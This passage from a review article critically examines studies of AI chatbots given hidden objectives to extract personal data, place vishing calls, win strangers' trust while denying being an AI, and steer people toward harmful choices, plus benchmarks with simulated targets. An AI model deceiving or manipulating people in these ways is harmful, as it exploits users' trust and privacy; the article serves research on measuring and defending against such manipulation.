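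People may also tell ordinary chatbots more in daily life than they told the benign one. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) examined people's own ChatGPT conversations and found that 60% to 70% of participants disclosed personal information early in the period it covers. People revealed personal information in more than 35% of turns when they used ChatGPT as a companion, compared with 18% to 20% when they used it as an adviser or assistant. These figures cannot simply replace the benign chatbot's, because people started these conversations for their own reasons and continued them over a longer time. But they suggest that a short paid chat gives an unusually low baseline, which would inflate any ratio calculated from it.

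### Obtaining a specified kind of information

The chatbots in the King's study collected any information they could get, but Zhang and colleagues gave some of theirs the harder objective of obtaining one specified class of information, such as financial or medical. Each of the 84 participants held nine conversations in about 50 minutes, one for every combination of three tasks (study, work and daily life) and three models.

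Each participant talked with one of seven versions of the chatbot. Four versions each used one approach throughout: gradual steering, confrontation, social influence or deception. A random version picked one of these approaches at each turn. The adaptive version first estimated how willing and how able the person was to disclose information, then chose an approach to match. The baseline version had the same hidden objective, and its software also reworded replies to seem less intrusive, but it used none of the four approaches.

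| Version | Conversations that yielded the specified class | Difference from baseline | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 32.7% | | |
| Confrontation | 46.2% | 13.5 points | 41.3% |
| Gradual steering | 49.5% | 16.8 points | 51.4% |
| Social influence | 53.5% | 20.8 points | 63.6% |
| Random | 56.8% | 24.1 points | 73.7% |
| Deception | 63.3% | 30.6 points | 93.6% |
| Adaptive | 73.3% | 40.6 points | 124.2% |

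These percentages are shares of conversations, not people. The same person could disclose something in seven conversations and nothing in the other two, so the adaptive version's 73.3% doesn't mean that 73.3% of people disclosed something.

The 205.4% in the paper's summary is the increase from a baseline success rate of 20.2% to an average of 61.7% across all the versions that used an approach, so the success rate roughly tripled. The figure doesn't come from this table, and it doesn't measure the improvement from adaptive choice.

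Zhang and colleagues do not explain why the baseline is 20.2% in one place and 32.7% in another. The averages differ too, since the six versions in the table average 57.1%, not 61.7%. The two sets of figures may weight the conversations differently. The benefit of using these approaches depends heavily on which set is used. One gives an increase of 41 percentage points, from 20.2% to 61.7%. The other gives an increase of 24 points, from 32.7% to 57.1%, which is a relative increase of only 75%.

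The social influence version succeeded in 53.5% of conversations, so it must have obtained an average of at least 0.535 items of the right class per conversation, but the paper reports an average of 0.31. Unless the two figures use different units, one of them must be wrong, and small differences between the approaches deserve little trust.

Both baselines also come from a chatbot that was already trying to obtain the information. The study did not test a chatbot without a hidden objective, so it cannot show how often people would have mentioned the information anyway. This is the main reason not to compare the Tsinghua figure of 205.4% with the King's figure of 12.5 times. The King's figure probably measures the effect of having a hidden objective, while the Tsinghua figure measures what the approaches add once a chatbot has one.

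The chatbots that sought any personal information provide a partial substitute. They obtained authenticating information, which includes login details, in none of their conversations, while chatbots that specifically sought it obtained some in 43.7%. People rarely mention such details by chance, so this is the study's best evidence that a specific objective changes what a chatbot obtains. However, the successes were not all equally serious. The team describes one participant who gave a phone number in return for a promised service, and another who refused to give a work password because company policy forbade it.

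### What 84 participants can show

The sample is smaller than the number of conversations makes it look. The seven versions and two kinds of objective make 14 groups, so if the groups were equal in size, each had six people. Each person had nine conversations, which makes 54 per group, but someone who is open with a chatbot in one conversation will probably be open in the next.

The adaptive version's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher than the random version's. This comparison is the most direct test of whether choosing the approach to suit the person helps, but a single unusually talkative student could account for the difference. In a group of six, replacing one person who never discloses the information with one who always does raises the success rate by 16.7 points. Participants did differ widely, and the most guarded disclosed about an eighth as much as the most open.

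The gap of about 40 points between the adaptive version and the baseline is more reliable, since two or three of the six people would have to behave completely differently to erase it. The study gives reasonable evidence that the approaches helped, but only a rough idea of how much, and it doesn't establish which approaches work better than others. The participants were mostly young and technically trained, with an average age of 23.7. Zhang and colleagues argue that such people are more careful than the public, so the true danger is greater. That may be right, but students who use chatbots every day might instead be more relaxed about them.

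Zhang and colleagues write in their summary that users rated the manipulative chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy, but the evidence on trust is weaker than this suggests. When the chatbots sought a specified class of information, there was no statistically significant difference in trust between the versions. The adaptive version's advantage in trust came from conversations in which it sought any personal information it could get. Some comments support the idea that people misread the chatbot's purpose. One participant thought it was asking for more information so that it could help better with the task. Others complained that their chatbot kept going off topic, but no one said this about the adaptive version.

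### What real information adds and what it costs

Real information has a great advantage over an invented secret because people have their own reasons to guard it. The participant who refused to give a work password was following a rule from outside the experiment. The people who gave the King's chatbots false ages were protecting their own information, even though the researchers could already see their true ages in Prolific's records. Zhan and colleagues take the false ages as a sign that participants behaved much as they would outside a study. The argument is fairly persuasive, but a paid participant who gains nothing from an accurate answer may also type anything to finish the task. In ordinary use, people have more reason to be truthful because a false answer can lead to worse advice.

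Paid participants also expect odd tasks. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific with an approval rate of 98% or more. These people have answered many personal questions from researchers, usually without harm, and may not find it strange when a chatbot asks where they live. Being paid also gives them a reason to continue a conversation they would otherwise close. Zhan and colleagues accept that participants' trust in the researchers may have carried over to the chatbots, but argue that it can't explain why people trusted some chatbots less than others. This argument supports the comparison between chatbots, but doesn't establish that as many people would disclose as much to a chatbot they found online.

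The exclusions could also have raised the counts. The team removed 30 people for too little interaction, and some of them may have stopped because the questions put them off. An attacker would count those people as failures. The Tsinghua study may be biased in the other direction, because Zhang and colleagues told participants beforehand that talking to chatbots may disclose private information, which could have made them more careful.

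Neither experiment provides much evidence about the personal information that matters most in a fraud. Participants in the King's experiment mostly disclosed ages and hobbies. The Tsinghua team never checked whether the authenticating details were genuine, which for a password would have required trying it.

### Studies from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment with a newer model, and the closest 2026 studies measure something slightly different. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) measured how far people's beliefs moved when they talked to a model with a hidden incentive. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points with GPT-4o, and by 15.8 points when the experiment was repeated with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people. Both averages ignore direction, so they include people who moved away from the model's position. The result is some evidence that findings about hidden incentives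 can carry over from one company's model to another's, but a change of belief is a poor guide to whether someone would reveal their salary.

*Tailored to you* (2026) addresses a limit of the King's experiment, which gave each person a single session. Participants talked to a chatbot over five days. The chatbot used summaries of earlier conversations for some participants, survey answers collected before the study for others, and no personal information for the rest. The groups did not differ in how much participants said they had disclosed, but counts of disclosures in the conversations tentatively suggest that people revealed more when the chatbot remembered them. None of the chatbots was malicious, but memory is now a common chatbot feature. If it leads people to reveal more without noticing, questionnaires will miss the increase, and single-session experiments will underestimate how much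 a malicious operator could collect over repeated conversations.

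## Experiments with invented secrets and harmless requests

Researchers can count how many people tell a chatbot their age, but they can't ethically collect people's passwords or take their savings. To study such requests, they use planted secrets, such as an invented password, and proxy requests, such as asking people to install a safe app.

### What the substitutes leave out

A password invented for an experiment lacks most of what makes people careful with a real one, such as years of habit and repeated warnings from banks and employers. The participant has known it for only a few minutes and may be reading it from a page. An invented secret usually also needs a fictional owner, so the participant has to play a role, and the instructions for that role influence how they behave.

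With a proxy request, participants can act as themselves and use their own phones, but they don't have to weigh a serious loss against their trust in whoever is asking. A researcher who compares two callers this way therefore has to assume that, of the people who agree to each caller's harmless request, about the same share would agree to a harmful one from that caller.

That assumption can fail. Suppose 40 out of 100 people install an app for one caller and 20 out of 100 install it for another. If 10% of the first group and 20% of the second would go on to send money, each caller would defraud four people, although the first looked twice as dangerous. This could happen if the first caller is good at getting small favours from many people and the second gains deeper trust from a few.

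### Phone calls to an invented company

The 2024 phone study by Figueiredo and colleagues used planted secrets to test automated *vishing*, which is phishing by phone call. Their system turned the participant's speech into text, passed it to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and read out the model's reply in a synthetic voice. The 240 participants each played a secretary at a fictitious company and could consult a page of company information during the calls. Some of the information was public, such as the address and annual revenue. The sensitive information included senior staff's direct phone numbers and the secretary's login details and social security number.

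Each participant took three calls in random order, without knowing that a machine was making them. Two of the callers asked only for public information. The third impersonated a colleague or business partner and tried to get one of three secrets: the chief executive's number, the login details or the social security number.

The team ran the study in four rounds of 60 people, with a stronger warning each time. People in the first round were told only to act professionally. The second round's instructions added that secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers. The third round's instructions also gave examples of sensitive information, which covered all three secrets. In the last round, a video explained that fraudsters had already attacked the company by phone and that employees were responsible for protecting its information.

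Overall, 124 people (52%) disclosed the secret. The rate fell from 77% in the first round to 33% in the last. The paper's breakdown of failed calls makes it possible to work out the results for each secret:

| Warning | Chief executive's number | Social security number | Login details | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| General | 17 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 35 of 60 (58%) |
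| With examples | 8 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 23 of 60 (38%) |
| Past attacks described | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| **All** | **49 of 80 (61%)** | **40 of 80 (50%)** | **35 of 80 (44%)** | **124 of 240 (52%)** |

The general warning made people more careful with the login details, but hardly changed how often they gave out the phone number. That dropped only when the warning listed direct numbers as sensitive. Groups of 20 are small, but the pattern suggests that many people in the first two rounds didn't realise the number was a secret. The 77% therefore partly measures how helpful people are with information nobody has asked them to protect, and the later rounds are a better test of social engineering.

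About a quarter of participants refused outright. Another 48 put the caller off, for example by offering to transfer the call to a colleague or asking for an email, and the system then hung up. A more persistent system might have obtained more, for example by trying the colleague too. Only three people gave false information, far fewer than among those who told the King's College chatbots about themselves, perhaps because people have little reason to lie to protect a company that doesn't exist.

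Successful calls lasted 92 seconds on average, compared with 109 seconds for all malicious calls. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer call gives the target more chances to detect the attack. But the system was designed to end the call once it had obtained the requested information, so successful calls would be shorter even if people grew no more suspicious over time.

### The cost of a successful call

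A malicious call cost about $0.385 on average, and nearly three-quarters of that paid for the synthetic voice. Dividing the cost of a call by the success rate gives the cost of a success:

- with no warning, $0.385 ÷ (46/60) ≈ $0.50
- in the last round, $0.385 ÷ (20/60) ≈ $1.16

These are 2024 prices for calls to volunteers whom the researchers paid to answer. A criminal would also have to obtain phone numbers, make many calls that nobody answers, and turn a password into money. Even in the study, the team rejected 20 people because their calls went to an answering machine. Still, the estimate shows that the conversation itself was already cheap, and that warnings more than doubled the cost of each success.

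### Whether people would guard a real secret in the same way

Figueiredo and colleagues accept that role-playing may have biased the results and that the rates can't be applied directly to real life. They tried to limit the bias by describing the tasks neutrally, encouraging professional behaviour and stressing confidentiality. They argue that the statistically significant trends point to an effect that could occur outside the experiment in some circumstances.

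The data support this modest claim. But a warning in a role-play is also an instruction on how to play the part, so some of the fall from 77% to 33% may reflect people following clearer instructions rather than becoming harder to deceive. The 33% is more striking, because those 20 people disclosed the secret after learning that protecting the company's information was part of their role. However, the role also required them to help callers, and they faced no penalty for failing in the role.

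People can behave differently in a role-play than they would at work, which could lead the study to overstate how readily employees disclose information. One participant gave the caller the invented number despite working for an IT company that never gives out its chief executive's direct number by phone, and was unsure afterwards whether this had been the right thing to do. The study could also understate disclosure, because it was open only to people who had agreed to take part in research involving deception, and they may be more alert than most employees.

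Figueiredo and colleagues suggest using the system in a company's own security training, where employees would be doing their real jobs. They accept that a comparison with human callers would have strengthened the study, but they didn't have the staff to make hundreds of calls. Without that comparison, readers can't tell from the 52% whether the model was better or worse than a person at obtaining the secrets.

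### Later phone studies and contests

*Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study that used human as well as synthetic voices, but no live conversation. It presented recordings or transcripts of scam calls to 4,100 American adults and assessed whether they would comply. Across five kinds of scam, the compliance rate was 16.5%. For calls that claimed a relative was in distress, up to 36% of participants would or might comply.

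The 16.5% and the 52% from 2024 measure different things, so the drop isn't evidence that people have become more careful. Figueiredo and colleagues counted what people disclosed in a live role-play, while the later study measured what people expected to do after hearing or reading someone else's call. People judging someone else's call are under no pressure to answer, and the caller can't adapt to their doubts. They may also admit to less than they would actually do.

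The more useful finding is that participants rated the best synthetic voices about as highly as the human ones, and sometimes slightly higher. Heiding and colleagues also estimated that human callers at American wages would lose money on such scams, while several of the AI systems could make a profit. They conclude that the main present danger is cheap automation, not unusual persuasiveness. The 2024 study also found low costs, although both estimates rely on success rates from experiments.

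AI systems have also placed live calls in contests at DEF CON, a hacking conference. IT Brew's *DEF CON's vishing competition shows off social engineering tricks* (2024) describes one in which two experienced human social engineers competed against an AI calling system. IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* identifies one of them as Stephanie Carruthers, IBM's chief people hacker. DirectDefense's *Hacking the Human Voice* describes another contest, from the winning team's side, in which teams built AI agents to place the calls. These contests show that such systems can work in real time before an audience, but a few calls by selected competitors can't establish how often people or machines succeed.

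### A week of messages with a person and a model

Gressel and colleagues compared a model with people and had participants talk as themselves. They recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks, used four in a pilot and enrolled the other 32. Ten withdrew, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. Participants believed the study was about how people form relationships online. For seven days, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, a person and a model instructed to deny being an AI. An ethics board had approved the deception.

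Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the model's side of the conversation, and GPT-4o summarised earlier days and took over during outages. Other software gave the model's messages a human pace and style, and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. The model and the human partners had similar invented backgrounds and a plan for each day, based on material from real scams but limited to friendship. The human partners came from the university and received six hours of training over two days.

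Each participant rated both partners, so someone who trusts everybody would raise both scores and leave the difference between them unchanged. This makes a small sample more informative than two separate groups of 11 would be. However, participants could compare the partners while talking to them, which a real victim can rarely do.

### What the trust scores measured

At the end of the week, participants rated their agreement with statements about each partner on a scale from 1 to 5. The model averaged 3.78 and the person 3.31, according to the WIRED report *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026). If participants trusted the two equally, a difference this large would arise less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007).

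Of the measures combined in the overall score, the model's lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = 0.004), which covers whether the participant could confide in the partner, and connection (p = 0.020), which covers whether the chats left them feeling more positive or less lonely. Its lead was weaker, and could more easily be due to chance, on reliability (p = 0.076), which covers whether the partner would keep a promise or turn up to a meeting, and on a scale for trust in online communication (p = 0.085). The study is therefore better evidence that people felt close to the model than that they thought it dependable.

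Participants also sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the model and the rest to the person. Gressel and colleagues interpret this as greater engagement, and one participant called the model's company almost addictive. But the model's software could restart a quiet conversation whenever that seemed appropriate, while the human partners took part as one of their duties at work. An operator would benefit from a chatbot that is always available, but the model's larger share of messages may reflect that availability rather than greater social skill. A study could separate the two by giving both partners the same hours and the same number of messages.

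Greenberg reports that only one participant realized unaided that a partner was an AI. After the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners had been a model, 20 of the 22 participants identified the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight, because people who know there was an AI reinterpret oddities they had excused. The question was also easier than the one they had faced during the week, since they only had to decide which of two partners seemed less human.

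In the phone study, after Figueiredo and colleagues told participants that the callers had been machines, 82% said they had suspected it immediately or after a few exchanges. Hindsight probably inflated that figure. If the memories are accurate, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed a secret gave it to a caller they already suspected was an AI, which would be puzzling. Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by asking participants an open question about the caller before revealing that it was a machine.

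### The request to install an app

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install an app. 46% of participants agreed when the model asked and 18% when a human partner did, which corresponds to 10 and 4 of the 22 people. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate of the difference. Even a much larger sample would not fix the following problems.

The person recommended a puzzle game, and the model recommended a productivity app under a different pretext. The model had also mentioned its app two days earlier, so its request was less abrupt. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests might have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to give each participant two different apps, but it doesn't explain why the model always recommended the same one. If the model had recommended the puzzle game to half of the participants and the productivity app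 to the other half, with the human partners doing the reverse, the effect of the app would have cancelled out. As it is, some of the gap may exist because people would rather try a productivity app than a game.

The human partners were also beginners. Greenberg writes that the researchers describe the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but according to the paper, these partners had six hours of training and lacked a real scammer's months of experience. Gressel and colleagues accept that they probably did worse than a criminal syndicate would. The result is evidence that a model can outperform briefly trained people at this task, but it is little evidence of how a model would compare with skilled fraudsters. The paper also doesn't report how many people played the human partner. If there were only two or three, one person who was awkward in conversation could have lowered the human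 result considerably.

Participants had to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner. Many real targets ignore a stranger's first message, so the experiment skipped the stage at which a scam loses most of its targets. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team. A request from someone connected with a university study is safer than one from a stranger, and participants may have thought that installing the app was part of the study. This applied to both partners, so it probably raised both rates more than it widened the gap between them.

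Gressel and colleagues attribute the ten withdrawals to the time commitment or a lack of interest, which they describe as unrelated to the study. But a real target who lost interest in the conversation would also escape. If all ten withdrawals count as refusals, 10 of the 32 people who began the week (31%) agreed to the model's request, still more than the 4 (13%) who agreed to the human partners' request.

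Despite these problems, participants in this experiment, unlike those in the phone study, were making decisions about their own phones and could not be certain that an obscure app was safe. The request also matches the way scam compounds work, where low-level staff only have to win enough trust to hand the victim over to a senior colleague. But installing a free app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings, and Gressel and colleagues do not treat the 46% as a prediction of how many people would lose money.

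### One experiment in several publications

The publications about these results all describe one experiment, although press coverage in the summer of 2026 could give the impression that a second team or a newer model had confirmed the results. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) cites a preprint from July 2026, but it describes 22 participants, a week of texting, and the same 46% and 18%. The version that Gressel and colleagues published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026 has the same figures, and Greenberg dates the experiment to early 2025.

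Most of the same team also published *The Industrialization of Messaging Scams in the LLM Era* (2026), which draws on their interviews with 145 insiders and discusses how criminals use language models. It adds evidence about motive, but the evidence that a model can win a stranger's trust still comes from 22 people and a model that Anthropic has since retired. Newer models may well do better at the same task, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

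### Whether psychological tactics add anything

The model in the messaging study followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, but the experiment can't show whether the plan helped. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar question with 233 participants, randomly assigning each person to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. The first had instructions to serve the user's interests. The second had a hidden objective to steer the user towards a particular harmful option. The third had the same objective and a list of established manipulation tactics.

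This study used hypothetical choices as a third substitute for real harm. Participants imagined either buying something, such as a fitness tracker, or dealing with an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a friend. They rated one good option and three harmful ones, talked to the chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated the options again.

| Chatbot | Switched to a harmful option: purchases | Switched to a harmful option: emotional problems | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: purchases | Mentioned signs of a hidden motive: emotional problems |
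|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% | 2.5% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% | 8.1% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% | 9.7% |

The hidden objective made a large difference, to which the list of tactics added almost nothing. The paper's summary gives slightly different purchase figures, including 35.8% for the neutral chatbot. With those figures, the effect of the hidden objective falls from about 33 percentage points to about 27, but the tactics still add nothing.

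The results for ratings are less clear, since the version with tactics had a larger effect on how participants rated the options for purchases but a smaller one for emotional problems. For purchases, more participants noticed signs of a hidden motive when the chatbot had the list of tactics, though the increase was only about six people. If the increase is real, the tactics made the chatbot less covert without making it more successful. With only about 40 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from the tactics.

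The comparison shows that a written list of manipulation tactics adds little for a model that already chooses its own methods. It doesn't show that the tactics don't work, because the chatbot without the list could still use any tactic that GPT-4o had learned in training. That chatbot was also given the user's personality traits, told to consider the user's vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy, and rewarded with points for steering the user to the harmful option.

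Other experiments mostly had similar results. In the King's College study, chatbots with psychological instructions obtained no more items than one that simply asked, and Google DeepMind's researchers found that more manipulative replies did not reliably produce more success. The Tsinghua experiment is the exception, but it had only about six people in each group. Testers should therefore not assume that a test is mild because it gives the model a goal but no tactics. Sabour and colleagues similarly conclude that someone who wants a chatbot to manipulate people may need no expertise in psychology, because giving it the objective can be enough.

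## Language models as simulated targets

The week-long messaging experiment used 22 people to test one model. Comparing ten current models in the same way would take hundreds of volunteers, and some of the models would be out of date before the results appeared. Many evaluators therefore have a second language model play the person. This makes it practical to repeat conversations thousands of times and to test every model on the same targets. Testers can also study requests for passwords or savings without deceiving or robbing a real person.

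The main question is whether a simulated person discloses information when a real one would. The evidence so far suggests that simulated people often behave differently from real ones, and that which model plays the target can affect the result more than which model is being tested.

### How a simulation runs

Testers start with a profile of the target. In *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), a set of security tests from Meta, a language model randomly generated profiles that included each person's occupation, interests, location and cultural background. For the cooking chatbot, a profile might describe a nurse who works nights and brings her own lunch.

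The target also needs information to protect, such as the name of the nurse's hospital. If the profile doesn't contain this information, the target has to make up an answer when the chatbot asks, and the judge can't tell a disclosure from an evasive lie. The testers then decide how guarded the target should be. They might tell it to behave like an ordinary person, to be careful with money, or never to reveal the name of the hospital.

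The two models then take turns. Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, express this as two functions, which in simplified form are:

- message = *F*(conversation so far, role, hidden objective)
- reply = *H*(conversation so far, personality)

Each model receives the whole conversation but only its own instructions. The team generated 900 conversations with a hidden malicious objective and 450 comparison conversations with that objective removed from *F* and everything else unchanged.

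Tests differ in when they end the conversation. Kumarage and colleagues stopped after ten turns, while other tests stop as soon as the target has revealed all the information it holds. With a fixed number of turns, the target has to keep replying. Many real people hang up or stop answering, so a simulation that doesn't allow this gives the model under test extra chances to succeed.

### OpenAI's word game and payment game

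The target in MakeMeSay, OpenAI's codeword game, doesn't learn that it was playing until the end, when it has to guess the word. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes tests in which GPT-4o always played the target, with 32 conversations for each codeword. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games. Deep research, OpenAI's research agent, won 24% without its web browser, less than GPT-4o did. Inspect Evals cites earlier results from 1,600 conversations per model, in which GPT-4o won 30% and the reasoning model o1 won 40%.

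The game distinguishes well between models, but its codewords are ordinary words such as "crate", which the target has no reason to protect. A model that can steer a conversation towards crates without arousing suspicion has a skill that would help in elicitation, but it may still fail to get a bank customer to read out a security code.

OpenAI used a similar game, MakeMePay, to test whether a model playing a con artist could get money from GPT-4o, which played someone who had just received $100. Across 1,000 conversations per model, GPT-4.5 received a payment most often, 57% of the time, but it often asked for very small sums. Deep research obtained the largest share of the money, 21%. It therefore looks like a weak manipulator in the earlier game but the strongest in MakeMePay when measured by the share of money obtained. OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering how it assesses persuasion,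 because real influence operations involve personalisation, large-scale distribution and repeated contact over time.

### Simulated victims of phishing

Meta's CyberSecEval 3 tested whether models could build rapport with a simulated victim and persuade it to compromise its security, for example by installing malware. Each model had 250 conversations. Four people also rated the models' persuasion in ten test cases on a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, Llama 3 405B 2.62 and Mixtral 8x22B 1.53. These ratings measure only how persuasive the attacker looked to human readers, and Wan and colleagues warn that the simulated victim may not have behaved like a person.

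Using one model in several roles can make results hard to interpret, as in Meta's tests. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Llama 3 70B played the victim and judged whether each attempt had succeeded. It judged 24% of its own attempts successful, compared with 14% of those by the much larger Llama 3 405B. The smaller model may have been better at this task, but it may also have been unusually good at persuading a copy of itself, or have judged its own style of writing more favourably. Using a different victim and a different judge would help to separate these explanations.

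SEConvo, another set of simulations, imitates approaches on LinkedIn. Ai, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Social Engineering Attacks in the Age of LLMs*, used GPT-4 Turbo to produce 1,400 dialogues in which a supposed recruiter, journalist, funder or academic collaborator contacts someone. In 840 of them, one model wrote both sides. These dialogues may be useful for training a scam detector, but they can't be used to measure deception, because the model writing the target's replies also had access to the attacker's goal.

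The other 560 dialogues used separate models for the attacker and the target, and the target was told to act like a typical person without training in social engineering. Human readers rated how clear the attacker's intentions were in a sample of the dialogues. Where malicious intent was clearest, only 8.8% of targets refused to give away any sensitive information. This percentage comes from a small sample, as people had read only about 80 of the malicious two-model dialogues. Ai and colleagues take it as a sign that unprepared language models protect information poorly, which is a safer conclusion than predicting that nine in ten LinkedIn users would also disclose sensitive information.

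### Instructions and training determine what the target reveals

A simulated target can also be very hard to get information from. *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026) gave one model an invented secret, such as which drawer held a notebook, and had another try to learn it in conversation. The first model kept the secret in 87.2% of 289 games. SEConvo's targets were told to play an ordinary person, whereas those in *AIDG* had to protect a secret. This is the most obvious difference between the studies, but the models and secrets also differed, so the studies are not a controlled comparison. Testers can probably get a disclosure rate near 10% or near 90% by changing the target's instructions, and neither rate is strong evidence of how people would behave.

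Money is easier to score than secrets because a target can give away part of it. In the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (*AREG*; Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026), one model has up to ten turns to get as much as possible of another model's $100. The model holding the money plays a shrewd consumer who wants to keep it. Eight models played 280 games, with each model facing every other model five times in each role. Each model received separate ratings for persuasion and resistance under a version of the Elo system from chess, which raises a player's rating after better results than expected.

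The two ratings had a correlation of only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 ranked first at persuading and fifth at resisting, while GPT-5.2 ranked the reverse. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two abilities are largely independent, but eight models are too few to show this. The correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.42), and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 0.8, so the true correlation could be strongly positive.

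All eight models also had a higher rating for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average. This is partly due to the rules of the game. Every rating started at 1,500, so if targets usually keep most of the money, resistance ratings rise and persuasion ratings fall across all models. Instructing targets to be more generous might reverse the pattern.

*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the same game to measure which side has more effect on the outcome. Fifteen AI agents played 1,049 games, with every agent facing every other in both roles. The identity of the agent holding the money explained 47% of the variation in how much was transferred, while that of the agent asking for it explained 2%. A few extreme agents account for some of this gap. Without three that almost never lost money and two that the researchers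 had trained to persuade, the figures were 22% and 4%.

All the agents holding money were instructed to keep as much as they could, but the share of games in which they refused the opening request ranged from 27% to 100%. Training explains at least some of the difference. After training on 8,000 dialogues in which the assistant always played the persuader, Qwen3-8B, a small model, gave away 83.5% of its money, up from 12.4%, although the training data contained no instruction to be generous. Testers who write a careful profile but choose the target model for convenience therefore leave much of the target's behaviour uncontrolled.

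### Do simulated people behave like real ones?

The largest direct comparison of simulated users with people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a test in which a simulated customer asks an AI agent to change a flight or return a purchase. They had 451 people play the customer instead, with the same agent and the same 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 simulated users.

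For each kind of behaviour, such as polite language or expressions of uncertainty, they calculated a similarity score:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

Here *M* is the value for the simulated users and *H* the value for people. If 10% of simulated messages and 30% of human ones expressed uncertainty, the score would be 100 × 20 / 40 = 50. An overall index combined these scores with measures of how often the agent succeeded and how users rated it. The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the team compared them with each other.

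The simulated customers were too cooperative and too similar to one another. They gave complete information early, showed little real uncertainty, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas real people were more likely to push back. The agent therefore succeeded more often with simulated customers than with real people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored only between 46.9 and 67.2.

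A target that gives complete information early is a serious problem for a test of social engineering, because it may disclose a fact that a person would have held back until asked. However, customers have good reason to tell an airline their booking number, and they usually have no reason to suspect its agent of a hidden objective. The people in the study were also playing roles, so their behaviour wasn't quite natural. Zhou and colleagues show that simulated users differ from people, but they don't show how large an error this would cause in a disclosure rate.

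*PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested whether models could predict the privacy choices of 1,000 real users from five earlier studies of chatbots, conversational agents and AI health consultations. Giving the models a description of each user improved their predictions, but the best model was right only 40.4% of the time. How poor that result is depends on how many answers each question offered, since random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two options and 10% with ten. Errors about individuals can also cancel out in an average, so a model might still estimate a group's disclosure rate well.

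The study also found that a person's stated attitude to privacy was often not the best predictor of what they did, so "cares about privacy" in a tester's profile may be a poor guide to how the target should behave. Users with a lot of chatbot experience were the hardest to simulate, which matters because they make up a growing share of the public.

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some real user behaviors and added some that real users don't show. The paper explores combining two simulators with different weaknesses as a partial remedy. In 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and human users in interactive settings as scarce.

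### Indirect arguments for realism

Some evaluators defend their simulated targets by comparing the results with earlier research on people. Kumarage and colleagues gave their targets different personality traits and found that attacks succeeded more often against agreeable and conscientious ones. They cite research showing that agreeable people find it hard to refuse requests and that conscientious people tend to follow instructions.

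This is weak support, because the target model has probably learned from its training text that agreeable people comply, and may simply be reproducing that pattern. The literature could also have supported the opposite result, since Kumarage and colleagues themselves cite research linking *low* conscientiousness to careless behaviour online.

Staab and colleagues made a different argument for their simulated users. They consider the chatbot's 59.2% accuracy similar to GPT-4's on real Reddit comments, and take this as a sign that the simulated users resembled real data. But GPT-4's accuracy on the Reddit comments was 85.5% overall. It was closer to the chatbot's on the hardest comments, some of which the team used to build the simulated users, but that figure, 69.2%, is based on no more than 23 facts. Even a perfect match would show only that the simulated users' clues were about as hard to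 interpret as real ones, not that people would give such clues to a chatbot that was steering them towards the subject.

Vulnerable people are probably the hardest to simulate. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* warns that its simulated targets may not reflect how susceptibility varies with age, financial literacy and familiarity with technology. Real people also have emotional reactions and can act outside the conversation. A frightened person may send money faster than a model would predict, but may also phone a daughter who recognises the scam.

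None of these studies ran the same chatbot, with the same hidden objective, against both people and simulated targets, which would be the most direct test of validity. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether simulated targets generally disclose more or less than people would, because their tendency to cooperate increases disclosure while an instruction to protect a secret reduces it.

### AI agents as the real victims

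Two benchmarks from November 2026 show how much a score depends on the target. Their targets are AI agents that handle payments, messages and other tasks for a user. A criminal could attack such an agent directly, so these agents are not stand-ins for people.

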